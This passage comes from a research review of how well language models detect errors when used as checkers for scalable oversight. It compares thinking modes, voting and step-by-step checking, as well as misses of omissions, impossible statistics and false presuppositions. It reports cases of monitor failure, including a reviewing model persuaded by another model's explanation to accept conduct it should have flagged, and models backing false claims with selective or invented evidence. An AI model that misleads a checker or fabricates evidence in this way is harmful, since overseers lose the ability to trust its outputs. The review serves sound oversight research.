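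Sun and colleagues attribute the weak results on analogies to overthinking, since those problems depend on surface similarities in meaning. The evidence for this is thin, because each field has only about 200 flawed and 200 sound solutions. Changes of two or three points could be due to chance, and only Qwen3-4B's score fell by more than that. The drops in abductive reasoning are more striking. Qwen3-4B fell to 5.8, so it must have either located fewer than 6% of the errors or accepted fewer than 6% of the sound solutions. The two Qwen3 models between 4B and 32B also lost six to eight points, while all four stronger checkers improved.

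With thinking on, Gemini and DeepSeek gained about one point on average, and GPT-5.5 gained nearly nine. The prompt told every model to "review and critique the solution step by step", so the models could reason in their answers even with thinking off, and differences in how much they wrote could explain the uneven gains. Because the experiment compares a thinking mode with ordinary written checking, it probably understates the benefit of thinking over giving a verdict with no written reasoning. The rankings also depended on the setting. GPT-5.5 scored below DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking off and above it with thinking on.

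### Could more suspicion explain the gains?

Location F1 is low for checkers that flag almost everything or almost nothing, but it can still rise when a cautious checker simply flags errors more readily. Suppose a checker locates 20% of errors and accepts 95% of sound solutions. If it then locates 40% and accepts 75%, its score rises from 33 to 52, although its false alarm rate has also risen by 20 percentage points.

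This matters for LSR-Ben because most of the models were cautious in this sense. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B located an average of 25% of the errors and accepted 74% of the sound solutions. Sun and colleagues report these two rates separately only with thinking off, so it is unknown how thinking changes the rate of false alarms.

Some of it can be worked out, though. A harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so location F1 is at most (*a* + *s*) / 2. Rearranged, with F1 written as a fraction:

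share of errors located − false alarm rate = *a* + *s* − 1 ≥ 2 × F1 − 1

The left side is a strict version of informedness in which a catch counts only if the checker names the right step. On physics, GPT-5.5 with thinking off located 41.3% of the errors and had a false alarm rate of 27.2%, so the difference between the two rates was 0.14. With thinking on, its F1 was 0.672, so the difference must have been at least 0.34. By the same calculation, thinking improved GPT-5.5's result in seven of the nine fields, no matter how its errors were split between misses and false alarms. In chemistry and analogies, the bound is too loose to show whether it improved. In deductive and mixed logic, the minimum improvement is small enough to be due to chance.

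A change in the threshold for flagging a solution can also raise informedness, as the previous section explained. Such a change is unlikely to account for most of GPT-5.5's gain, because the model already flagged about 31% of sound solutions with thinking off, and there was little reason to expect it to flag more readily with thinking on. For each of the other six models, the bound establishes an improvement in at most three fields. Their gains could come from better detection, a greater tendency to flag solutions, or both.

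### When the solution comes from a stronger model

In an appendix to their study of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B checkers in thinking mode with the ordinary checkers, which write only a short explanation. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge, and logic or science questions in ordinary language. A solution counted as wrong if its final answer was wrong, so these results measure how well the checkers judged whole solutions, not whether they could locate the errors.

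The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, with 64 attempts each. Ordinary checkers wrongly rejected more correct solutions on hard problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong ones. In thinking mode, checkers caught a larger share of wrong solutions as problems became easier. The paper shows this in charts and gives no exact figures.

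Thinking probably helps a checker solve easy problems itself, but on hard problems its own wrong answer can mislead it. Zhou and colleagues found direct signs of this second effect in GPT-4o, one of the ordinary checkers. On hard problems, 39% of its false alarms came with a mistake in its own attempted solution.

The danger is easy to calculate for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution, because none matches its answer, but it rejects only about half of the wrong solutions, because the rest match. Its catch rate is about 50%, its false alarm rate is 100% and its informedness is about −0.5, far worse than guessing. Some ordinary checkers did perform worse than chance on the hardest language problems. Longer reasoning would help such a checker only if it led to the right answer.

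Even with thinking, checkers still missed more errors when a stronger model wrote the solution. Among the ordinary checkers, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used the same problems for every writer, so harder problems do not explain the drop. The two Qwen3 checkers in thinking mode also caught fewer errors as the writers became stronger. Their charts suggest a smaller drop, from high catch rates to middling ones, but it is hard to say how much smaller without numbers. A benefit measured on weak models' errors may therefore not carry over to the strong models that scalable oversight is meant to supervise.

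### Choosing the better of two answers

A third experiment avoids the problem of suspicion by asking models to compare answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed small Qwen3 models two answers to the same request and asked which was better. A judge that must pick one of two answers cannot improve its accuracy by flagging more of them, so any rise in accuracy means it has become better at telling good answers from bad ones.

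The items came from RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs, and each pair appeared in both orders. The table shows how Qwen3-4B's verdicts with thinking on overlapped with its verdicts with thinking off.

| Category | Both right | Only thinking right | Only direct answering right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 79.85% | 16.58% | 1.72% | 1.86% |
| Difficult chat | 56.26% | 22.53% | 3.96% | 17.25% |
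| Safety | 81.54% | 6.15% | 2.70% | 9.60% |
| Ordinary chat | 93.43% | 2.66% | 1.82% | 2.10% |

On the reasoning items, thinking corrected almost ten verdicts for each one it made wrong. These shares imply that direct answers were right about 82% of the time. The paper's main results give a figure of 77%, which would make the benefit slightly larger. In ordinary chat, thinking corrected only about three verdicts for every two it made wrong.

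Thinking also made the judge less sensitive to padding. When the researchers had another model add extra text to the worse answer, Qwen3-4B kept its verdict 83% of the time with thinking and 74% without. This is an encouraging sign that thinking could help judges find errors in long, fluent arguments.

With thinking, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 52% to 70% on the reasoning items but stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety, where more text could not make up for its lack of ability.

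However, comparing two answers is easier than most checking, because a judge can look for errors where the answers disagree, which is impossible with a single argument. In the FindTheFlaws results, o3 named more errors when it saw both the correct and the flawed solution. The experiment with paired answers also used models of at most 4 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is for current leading models.

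### One long check or several short ones

Developers can use extra computation by letting a model write a longer check, running the same check several times and taking a vote, or checking each step separately. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compared these methods on ProcessBench, using reasoning models that already wrote long checks. Solutions had 7.56 steps on average, so checking every step separately took about as much computation as checking the whole solution eight times.

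| Checker | One check | Eight checks with a vote | One check per step | Repeated checks per step with votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Checking each step separately beat voting for all four models with similar compute, probably because a model can skip over a plausible step when checking a whole solution but has to examine a step it is given on its own. The same change raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, from 45.0 to 60.0.

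The method in the last column uses much more compute. Checking every step eight times takes about 60 checks per solution. The two stronger models scored seven or eight points higher with this method than with a single check.

Average performance rises steadily with the number of reasoning tokens, as the paper concludes, but performance on the easiest problems does not. On the school-level set, the 32B imitation of DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.9 with one check, 82.2 with a vote and 80.3 with a check per step. It did better than with one check only when voting was combined with a check per step, which scored 86.6. On the hardest set, the scores in the same order were 67.7, 72.5, 75.0 and 80.3. Extra checking seems to help most where a single check often fails.

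Checking every step also gives a checker more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags each sound step with probability *q*, independently, then its false alarm rate on a sound solution of *n* steps is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 2% and eight steps, that is 15%. In a related experiment in the same paper, models had to pick correct answers to mathematics, science and coding problems. The step-by-step checkers showed this kind of trade-off, accepting fewer wrong answers than whole-answer checkers but rejecting more right ones. For ProcessBench itself, the paper gives only combined scores.

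### How voting treats subtle errors

Voting has a weakness that average scores can hide. As an invented example, suppose a checker flags an obvious error 60% of the time, a subtle error 30% of the time and a sound claim 10% of the time. The table shows the results these rates would give for five independent checks under two rules.

| | One check | Flag if at least three of five do | Flag if any of five does |
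|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious error | 60% | 68% | 99% |
| Subtle error | 30% | 16% | 83% |
| Sound claim | 10% | 1% | 41% |

A majority vote removes nearly all the false alarms but also halves the catch rate for subtle errors, because it misses any error that most checks miss. Flagging a claim whenever any check finds an error catches most subtle errors but also raises many false alarms, so it suits a process in which someone can examine each reported fault with little effort. In practice, repeated checks are less useful than this calculation suggests, because checks by the same model share blind spots.

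ProcessBench may provide an example. Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.8 with a single check in the 2025 comparison, but Zheng and colleagues report 5.1 with a vote over eight checks. Perhaps only a few of the eight checks found each error, so those findings were outvoted. The scores come from different papers, so the settings may also have differed.

### Changing how the checker works

How the checking text is organised can matter as much as how long it is. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* compares several procedures on the school-level part of ProcessBench. Unlike most of these studies, it reports results for flawed and sound solutions separately. The table shows the share of errors located, with the false alarm rate in brackets. The first procedure checks the whole solution at once, the second starts by listing the premises of each step, and GoV is another structured method.

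| Model | Whole solution | Premises first | GoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46% (2%) | 58% (16%) | 68% (5%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% (7%) | 69% (25%) | 71% (3%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69% (6%) | 64% (11%) | 69% (7%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% (21%) | 78% (17%) | 80% (5%) |

Listing premises first raised the share of errors that Qwen2.5-32B located by 12 percentage points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 14 points. GoV raised the share located by 22 points and the false alarm rate by only four. DeepSeek-V3.2 located about the same share of errors under all three procedures, but GoV cut its false alarm rate from 21% to 5%, a benefit that a study reporting only located errors would have missed.

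### What an extra catch costs

None of these studies reports how much computation it takes to find each additional error. Jayarao and colleagues come closest, because they measured the computation each method used. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on reasoning items, with the computation for one direct verdict set to 1. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Method | Accuracy | Computation per verdict | Extra computation per additional right verdict |
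|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 77.1% | 1.0 | – |
| Repeated direct answers, combined | 77.8% | 3.0 | about 280 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 79.2% | 8.7 | about 370 |
| Marking guidelines in the prompt | 78.5% | 1.3 | 18 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 1.6 | 6 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 2.5 | 8 |

Repeating direct answers used more compute than thinking and barely improved accuracy, presumably because a model that misses an error once usually misses it again. Giving the model a reference answer was about as efficient as thinking, but an overseer of advanced AI may not have one. The exception was safety, where marking guidelines helped more than thinking, raising accuracy from 84% to 95%, compared with 88% for thinking.

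These computation figures include reading the prompt, which makes thinking look cheaper than a count of written tokens would. They also come from pairs in which one answer is always worse. When few claims are false, each extra catch costs far more:

extra cost per extra catch = (cost with reasoning − cost without) / (base rate × rise in catch rate)

Suppose reaching a verdict with reasoning takes 2.5 times as much compute as a direct verdict and raises the share of false claims caught by 20 percentage points. Each additional catch then takes as much extra compute as 15 direct verdicts if half the claims are false, and 375 if 2% are. These figures exclude the work of investigating false alarms.

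Jayarao and colleagues suggest answering easy cases directly and using thinking for hard ones. This saves money only if the system can identify the hard cases. A subtly false claim looks like an easy case, so a direct checker may accept it with confidence and never pass it on for thinking.

### When more reasoning makes a verdict worse

Averages hide the individual cases in which reasoning turns a right verdict into a wrong one. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. They had five open models reason about each question, cut the reasoning off after each tenth of its length, and made the model answer at that point.

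On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full reasoning, and it rose fastest over the last 40% of the reasoning. But the answers to 7–11% of questions changed from right to wrong, as did 4–5% on the broader MMLU-Pro. Confidence rose for wrong answers as well as right ones, so high confidence after long reasoning did not reliably indicate a correct answer.

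The gains depended on the content of the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with random tokens of the same length changed accuracy by −4 to +4 points. Replacing it with reasoning from a different question changed accuracy by −18 to +3 points, so irrelevant reasoning often lowered accuracy.

In another test, which resembles checking, the researchers gave a model the start of the reasoning that had led another, usually weaker, model to a wrong answer. The receiving model either answered at once or continued to reason first. The table shows how often it reached the right answer on GPQA Diamond, across the pairs of models.

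| Amount of faulty reasoning supplied | Answered at once | Reasoned further |
|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 21–34% | 43–68% |
| First 80% | 16–25% | 26–50% |

Further reasoning helped in both cases, but less when the model had read more of the faulty argument, perhaps because a longer argument is harder to recover from. The questions on which the first model was still wrong after 80% of its reasoning may also have been harder. The second model treated the text as its own thinking, whereas a checker judges text presented as someone else's work and may be more critical.

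*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which average accuracy falls as models reason for longer. Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted these but relied too heavily on familiar problem framings. In prediction tasks, longer reasoning could shift models from sensible assumptions to accidental patterns in the data. *HOLogicBench* (2026), which tests how models apply rules about other rules, found that thinking helped most when models had to combine or select policies. It helped little or did some harm on other types of rule, sometimes because the model added assumptions that the problem did not support or misapplied exceptions.

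None of these tasks tested error detection, but they suggest ways a checker could go wrong. It may reject a sound step because it added an unsupported assumption, or miss a false step because it followed an irrelevant detail.

### The comparisons side by side

In the table, only the comparison of checking procedures and the work by Chegini and colleagues from the previous section report both catches and false alarms. The comparison of checking procedures did not compare results with thinking on and off, and Chegini and colleagues used mostly safety and hallucination data.

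| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Change in catch rate | Change in false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Solutions | Different models, with and without reasoning training | Not isolated; location F1 was 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini | Not isolated |
| Sun and colleagues | Weights, solutions, prompt | Thinking off or on | Not reported; average location F1 rose by 0.6 to 8.8 points | Not reported |
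| Zhou and colleagues | Weights, solutions | Ordinary checking or thinking | No figures; with thinking, higher on easier problems | No figures; lower on easier problems in both modes |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Weights, answer pairs | Thinking off or on | Does not apply to a choice of two; accuracy on reasoning items rose from 77% to 96% for the 4B model | Does not apply |
| *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* | Weights, solutions | Number and type of checks | Not reported; location F1 rose by 7 to 32 points with repeated checks per step | Not reported |
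| *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* | Weights, solutions | Checking procedure | Errors located: −5 to +22 points | −16 to +18 points |
| Chegini and colleagues | Weights, texts | Reasoning off or on | Fell in all 19 comparisons | Held at no more than 1% |

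## False claims that longer reasoning still misses

Longer reasoning helps less when the checker can't test a false claim by redoing a step. The argument may be missing a premise, a number may look carefully worked out, or the question may already assume the falsehood. Models still miss many of these errors when they reason first, though a model that misses one can often find it under a different prompt.

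### Missing premises

An argument with a missing premise may contain no false sentence, but it falsely implies that its conclusion follows. Step 3 of the van solution, for example, relies on the unstated assumption that the van spends equal time at each speed.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared omissions with contradictions and hallucinations. They had GPT-4V write step-by-step explanations of verdicts on 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote such a sentence to deny its main claim. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the text supported.

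The paper's 2026 revision tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They caught 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of hallucinations. The study's 800 human readers showed a similar pattern, flagging 39% of omissions, 69% of contradictions and 66% of hallucinations.

Park and colleagues also ran the same check five times on 50 explanations of each type. The checks caught contradictions every time and hallucinations 95.6% of the time, but omissions only 28.4% of the time. The researchers call omission detection unstable, but their results also suggest that the check consistently misses some omissions. If every omission had a 28.4% chance of being caught in each check, five checks together would catch about 81% of them. They caught 42% and missed the other 58% every time, so repeating the check would not have recovered most of the misses.

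An omission leaves the checker no text to point at, unlike a contradiction or an invented detail. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify what someone has removed from a document. Reasoning models often wrote three times as many thinking tokens as the document contained and still did poorly. They also did worse when less was missing. Inserting placeholders at the gaps helped substantially, but a checker can do that only if it already knows where the gaps are.

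The wording of the question made a large difference in Park and colleagues' experiment. The informedness figures below are calculated from their rates.

| Instruction to the checker | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught | False alarm rate | Informedness, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% | 0.11 |
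| Use definitions of the three error types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% | 0.59 |
| Also check for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% | 0.40 |

Defining the error types improved detection, raising the catch rate for omissions by 48 points without adding false alarms. The extra instruction to check for a missing premise mostly made the checker more likely to flag any claim, true or false. The headline rates for the six models seem to come from the general question, and they probably understate what the models can do. But an overseer can only ask about types of error they have thought of. The study also did not compare the models with thinking on and off, and its limit of 1,500 output tokens left the commercial models little room to reason.

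*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of reasoning. Its checkers compared notes of medical consultations with the transcripts. Each flawed note either lacked one fact, such as a patient's allergy to an antibiotic, or contained one added or altered fact. Without reasoning, eight versions of a GPT-based checker scored 0.79–0.94 at ranking sound notes above notes with added or altered facts, but 0.50–0.63 when the flaw was an omission. Guessing would score 0.5.

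The researchers then used an optimisation program to rewrite the prompt. The new prompt instructs the checker to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. Without reasoning, it barely distinguished between single notes, flagging 23% of those with omissions and 22% of complete ones. With a reasoning budget, it flagged 37% and 6%. The researchers chose the threshold for the second result after the fact, which may make the result look better than it is. However, the ranking score for omissions, which needs no threshold, also rose from 0.55 to 0.67.

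Even with reasoning, omissions remained harder to detect than added or altered facts under an ordinary prompt. Fox and colleagues repeated two of their designs with a Gemini model whose reasoning they could not turn off. It scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

### Impossible numbers from a credible method

An analyst studies 2,400 customer accounts and reports that 75% of customers stay, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A confidence interval expresses how far chance in the sample could have moved the estimate, and this one is far too narrow:

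standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.88 percentage points

95% interval ≈ 75% ± 1.96 × 0.88 = 73.3% to 76.7%

The analyst would need about 8 million accounts to justify the reported interval. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, put claims like this into workplace message threads where four sources disagreed, and asked models for their own estimate. They measured how far each model followed the analyst:

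weight = (model's estimate − mean of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − mean of the other sources)

A weight of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. The researchers compared valid statistics with impossible ones, keeping the method description the same. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B with thinking off and on. In both modes, every model's average weight for impossible statistics was within 0.03 of its weight for valid ones, and thinking did not make any of the models better at telling the two apart.

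The models could do the arithmetic. When shown the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, six models identified the impossible interval in 95–100% of their reviews. Because they also criticised every valid claim, a review counted as a success only if it named the specific flaw.

However, the average covers three cases, and in one of them some models did discount the impossible interval. That case was customer retention, where the models most reliably recognised the flaw. With thinking on, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst about the same influence with the impossible interval as with no statistics, which Pradhan and Goley regard as the rational response. They compare thinking modes only on the average of the three cases, so thinking may have helped in this one.

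They argue that the fault precedes reasoning, partly because it appears in both modes. They also trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. A probe that separated suitable from unsuitable methods in one field also worked in the others, scoring 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. A probe for impossible numbers scored 0.87 and 0.88 across fields when the claim appeared alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when it appeared in a thread.

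In a causal test, the researchers had Qwen3-32B answer without reasoning. They scrambled its internal representation of the analyst's message, then restored it one layer at a time to see how much of the original answer returned. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. The model therefore seems to respond to the type of method early on, without checking whether the numbers fit it.

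Pradhan and Goley argue that the early representation is enough to produce the fault, but acknowledge that they have not shown it drives the answer when a model reasons at length. The reasoning texts support that caution. In the retention case, models questioned the interval in 12–29% of runs, but still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of those. Opus 4.5 called one interval "extraordinarily narrow", yet described the analyst's figure as the most methodologically rigorous and adopted it. It noticed the flaw but gave it little weight, which may be partly reasonable because a misreported interval does not prove the estimate wrong and the other sources described their methods in less detail.

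The researchers also tried a checklist that told models to compare precision with sample size, look for correlations that were too high, and consider whether the method suited the study. They conclude that it produced blanket scepticism, but their figures are more encouraging. The table gives the weights for valid and impossible statistics, with the checklist columns calculated from the published changes.

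| Model | Valid / impossible, ordinary prompt | Gap | Valid / impossible, checklist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.42 / 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.28 |

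The gap widened for all six models, although Opus and Sonnet also became much warier of valid statistics. As with omissions, the prompt helped by specifying what to look for. Pradhan and Goley call the checklist deliberately unrealistic, because its writer has to know the likely flaws in advance.

### False assumptions in the question

A presupposition is an assumption that a question or claim takes for granted. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928", which presupposes that there were Oscars in 1928. The first ceremony was in 1929, but a checker might look for a Bollywood winner from 1928 without questioning that assumption.

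In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into user requests. Each claim appeared in five versions, from a neutral question to a demand for an article citing evidence supporting the claim. The table compares six models with less and more reasoning, averaged over the five versions. "Less" means the minimal setting for GPT-5 Mini and no reasoning for the others.

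| Model | False claims challenged, less → more reasoning | True claims supported, less → more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% → 58.1% | 64.2% → 75.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.7% → 67.2% | 76.8% → 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.7% → 66.3% | 80.0% → 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% → 68.3% | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% → 73.2% | 70.4% → 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% → 73.7% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

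Every model challenged more false claims with more reasoning, but the models still left 26–42% unchallenged. Qwen3-8B also supported fewer true claims, so part of its gain probably came from a greater tendency to challenge any claim. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash challenged more false claims and supported more true ones. Some of that improvement may have come from taking a side more often, because models gave fewer neutral responses when they reasoned.

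The strength of the wording still mattered, and models with reasoning left 37–70% of false claims unchallenged when the user demanded an article. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3-32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the reasoning expressed uncertainty. Most of those responses then introduced small factual errors while gathering support and carried them through to a confident conclusion. In 43% of the 240 responses, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost all of it in answers to requests for a report or article. The models had used their reasoning to support the false claim, and more reasoning of that kind would not have helped them detect it.

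Roy Dipta and Ferraro try to prevent this by changing the questions before the reasoning starts. A model first turns the claim into questions, such as "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" It then splits each question so that every part gets examined: was there an Oscar in 1928, if so, did a Bollywood film win it, and if so, which one? A reasoning model then uses these questions and the evidence to judge the claim.

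They tested the method with reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and o4-mini, measuring balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of true claims accepted. On biomedical claims, under one prompt, balanced accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.7% with the simple questions and to 77.7% with the split ones. The full rise corresponds to an increase in informedness from 0.45 to 0.55. Under a better prompt, the total gain was less than one point. On Wikipedia claims, splitting the questions slightly lowered accuracy under two of the three prompts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from breaking the claim into questions, and removing the presuppositions adds little.

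### Claims that arrive with a persuasive justification

Checkers often see a claim together with its author's reasons. In the workplace threads, adding a sound method and valid statistics to the analyst's bare claim raised the weight models gave it by an average of 0.45. Much of that increase is sensible, since a good method is a reason to trust a result. But thinking increased the effect of the presentation from 0.11 to 0.24 for Qwen3-32B and by smaller amounts for Sonnet and Opus, while reducing it slightly for Haiku.

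*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports one case in which a model's explanation of its conduct persuaded a reviewing model to accept conduct that the reviewer should have flagged. Withholding explanations is not a general solution, because some oversight methods, such as prover-verifier games, need them.

### What would expose each error

A useful way to sort the surviving errors is by what the checker lacked. The four possibilities predict different effects from longer reasoning.

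| What the checker lacked | Expected effect of longer reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | It catches more errors with the same question and information | A miscalculated step |
| Knowledge | It helps little until someone supplies the fact | A false statement about a fact the model never learned |
| Outside evidence | It cannot settle the claim, but may show that evidence is missing | A conclusion that depends on a record the checker hasn't seen |
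| A different question | It helps little until the prompt asks for the right check | A missing premise |

This fits well with the earlier results on computation and knowledge. Thinking helped GPT-5.5 locate errors in physics solutions, and it helped models much more with facts they had stored than with facts they had not.

A good checker should say when evidence is missing. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested this by withholding either the picture or the text from records about films. With thinking on, two models called the remaining evidence insufficient in 24% of cases, but restoring the missing part changed 78% of their answers, so even with reasoning they did not reliably recognize that they needed more evidence.

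The evidence for the last row is more mixed. In the moral scenarios, defining omissions was enough to improve detection, consistent with the table. But in the clinical notes, telling the model to list and check facts barely helped on single notes until it also had room to reason. Detecting those omissions took both a different question and more computation, so the rows can overlap.

The impossible statistics fall into more than one row. Every model could do the short calculation needed to check the retention interval when asked to review that claim, so the models had lacked the right question. They did worse on the marketing claim, identifying its flaw in at most 23% of reviews even when asked to review it alone. The analyst had run a test across 14 regions and reported a *p*-value, a measure of how easily chance could have produced the result, of 0.00003. There are 3,432 ways to split 14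 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual split with all the others cannot give a *p*-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The models may have lacked the statistical knowledge to see this. But the analyst didn't say in the message that the *p*-value came from that kind of test, so a careful checker might also need to ask which test was used.

It is less clear why models miss false presuppositions. Reasoning exposed some of them, and better questions raised scores by a few points in the claim-checking experiments. Models could miss the rest because they lack the relevant facts or because they tend to agree with the user, and the published results do not distinguish between these causes.

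Other errors from earlier sections also fit the table. Asking a checker only whether the final answer is right is the wrong question for finding faulty reasoning behind a correct verdict. Detecting errors by stronger models may take more knowledge or computation than the checker has. Finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument may take more computation than anyone has available.

A model could in principle learn to generate the right question while it reasons, which would move errors from the last row to the first. Current training may not encourage this. Pradhan and Goley followed OLMo 3 through four stages of training, the last two of which rewarded correct answers to checkable problems. The difference in weight between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, but the difference between valid and impossible numbers grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. They suggest training models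 on problems whose premises are sometimes false.

Researchers could rerun a checker on the errors it missed, changing only one thing each time by giving it more reasoning, a narrower question, the relevant fact, or the original source. This would measure how common each kind of miss is. None of these studies ran all four tests on the same errors, so the share of misses that more computation alone could fix is still unknown.

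## Errors in research papers and mathematical proofs

A research paper can contain hundreds of checkable claims across its text, tables, equations and citations. A checker is unlikely to give each claim the attention it could give a step in the van solution. False alarms also add up even faster than in a short solution. By the earlier formula for checking every step, a false alarm rate of 0.5% per claim would produce at least one false alarm on 78% of sound papers with 300 claims.

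### One planted error in a policy paper

Between January and April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Reviewing them all by hand would have cost too much, so *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI checkers could review them.

CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) is a codebook that classifies the errors a checker should find. For example, a hypothetical paper might report a positive effect of 15 percentage points with a *p*-value of 0.02, based on US Census Bureau data and a particular kind of regression. These claims need different checks. A checker can compare the effect with the results table, but it needs the data files or the code to confirm which data the analysis used.

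The main test measures how often a checker detects a single error planted in a paper. The first reasoning models, about 18 months before the study, caught around 30% of these errors. By February 2026 the best models caught about five in six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. These are different models, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from longer reasoning.

The number of false alarms that accompanied the 99% result is also unknown, because the researchers measured precision (the share of a checker's flags that are right) on an older system. That system, Codex 5.5 at high effort, had the best catch rate when they selected it.

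Catch rates fell when a paper contained more than one error. Even if they had stayed the same, finding every error in a paper would be harder than finding one. A checker that catches each error 99% of the time, independently, would find all ten errors in 90% of papers with ten. If it caught each error five times in six, it would find all ten in only 16%. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable to identify which papers needed a human reviewer.

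The lowest price of catching 50% of errors fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price of catching 20% fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of mostly open models were especially good value. But checkers at these prices miss at least half of the errors, which would be too many for most oversight purposes.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that CRED covers every error. If the codebook omits a type of error, failing to detect it cannot lower a checker's score, however often that error occurs in real papers.

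### The same models with and without reasoning

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had some of the same models review them with and without extended reasoning. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made harder ones, often by deleting information readers would need. A language model then judged which review comments matched a planted error. The fifth column is calculated from the published counts.

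| Model | Reasoning | Errors caught, of 100 | Review comments | Comments per error caught | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 66 | 704 | 10.7 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 71 | 512 | 7.2 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 60 | 421 | 7.0 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 56 | 278 | 5.0 | $0.32 |

Reasoning raised one model's catch rate and lowered the other's, and Litvak warns that differences of a few errors mean little in a sample this small. The number of comments changed much more, falling by 27% for GPT-5.5 and 34% for GPT-5.4. With reasoning, the models therefore found about as many planted errors while leaving the paper's author fewer comments to read.

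It is less clear whether they also became more accurate, because Litvak did not check the comments that matched no planted error. The original papers had faults of their own, so some of the comments that disappeared with reasoning may have been right.

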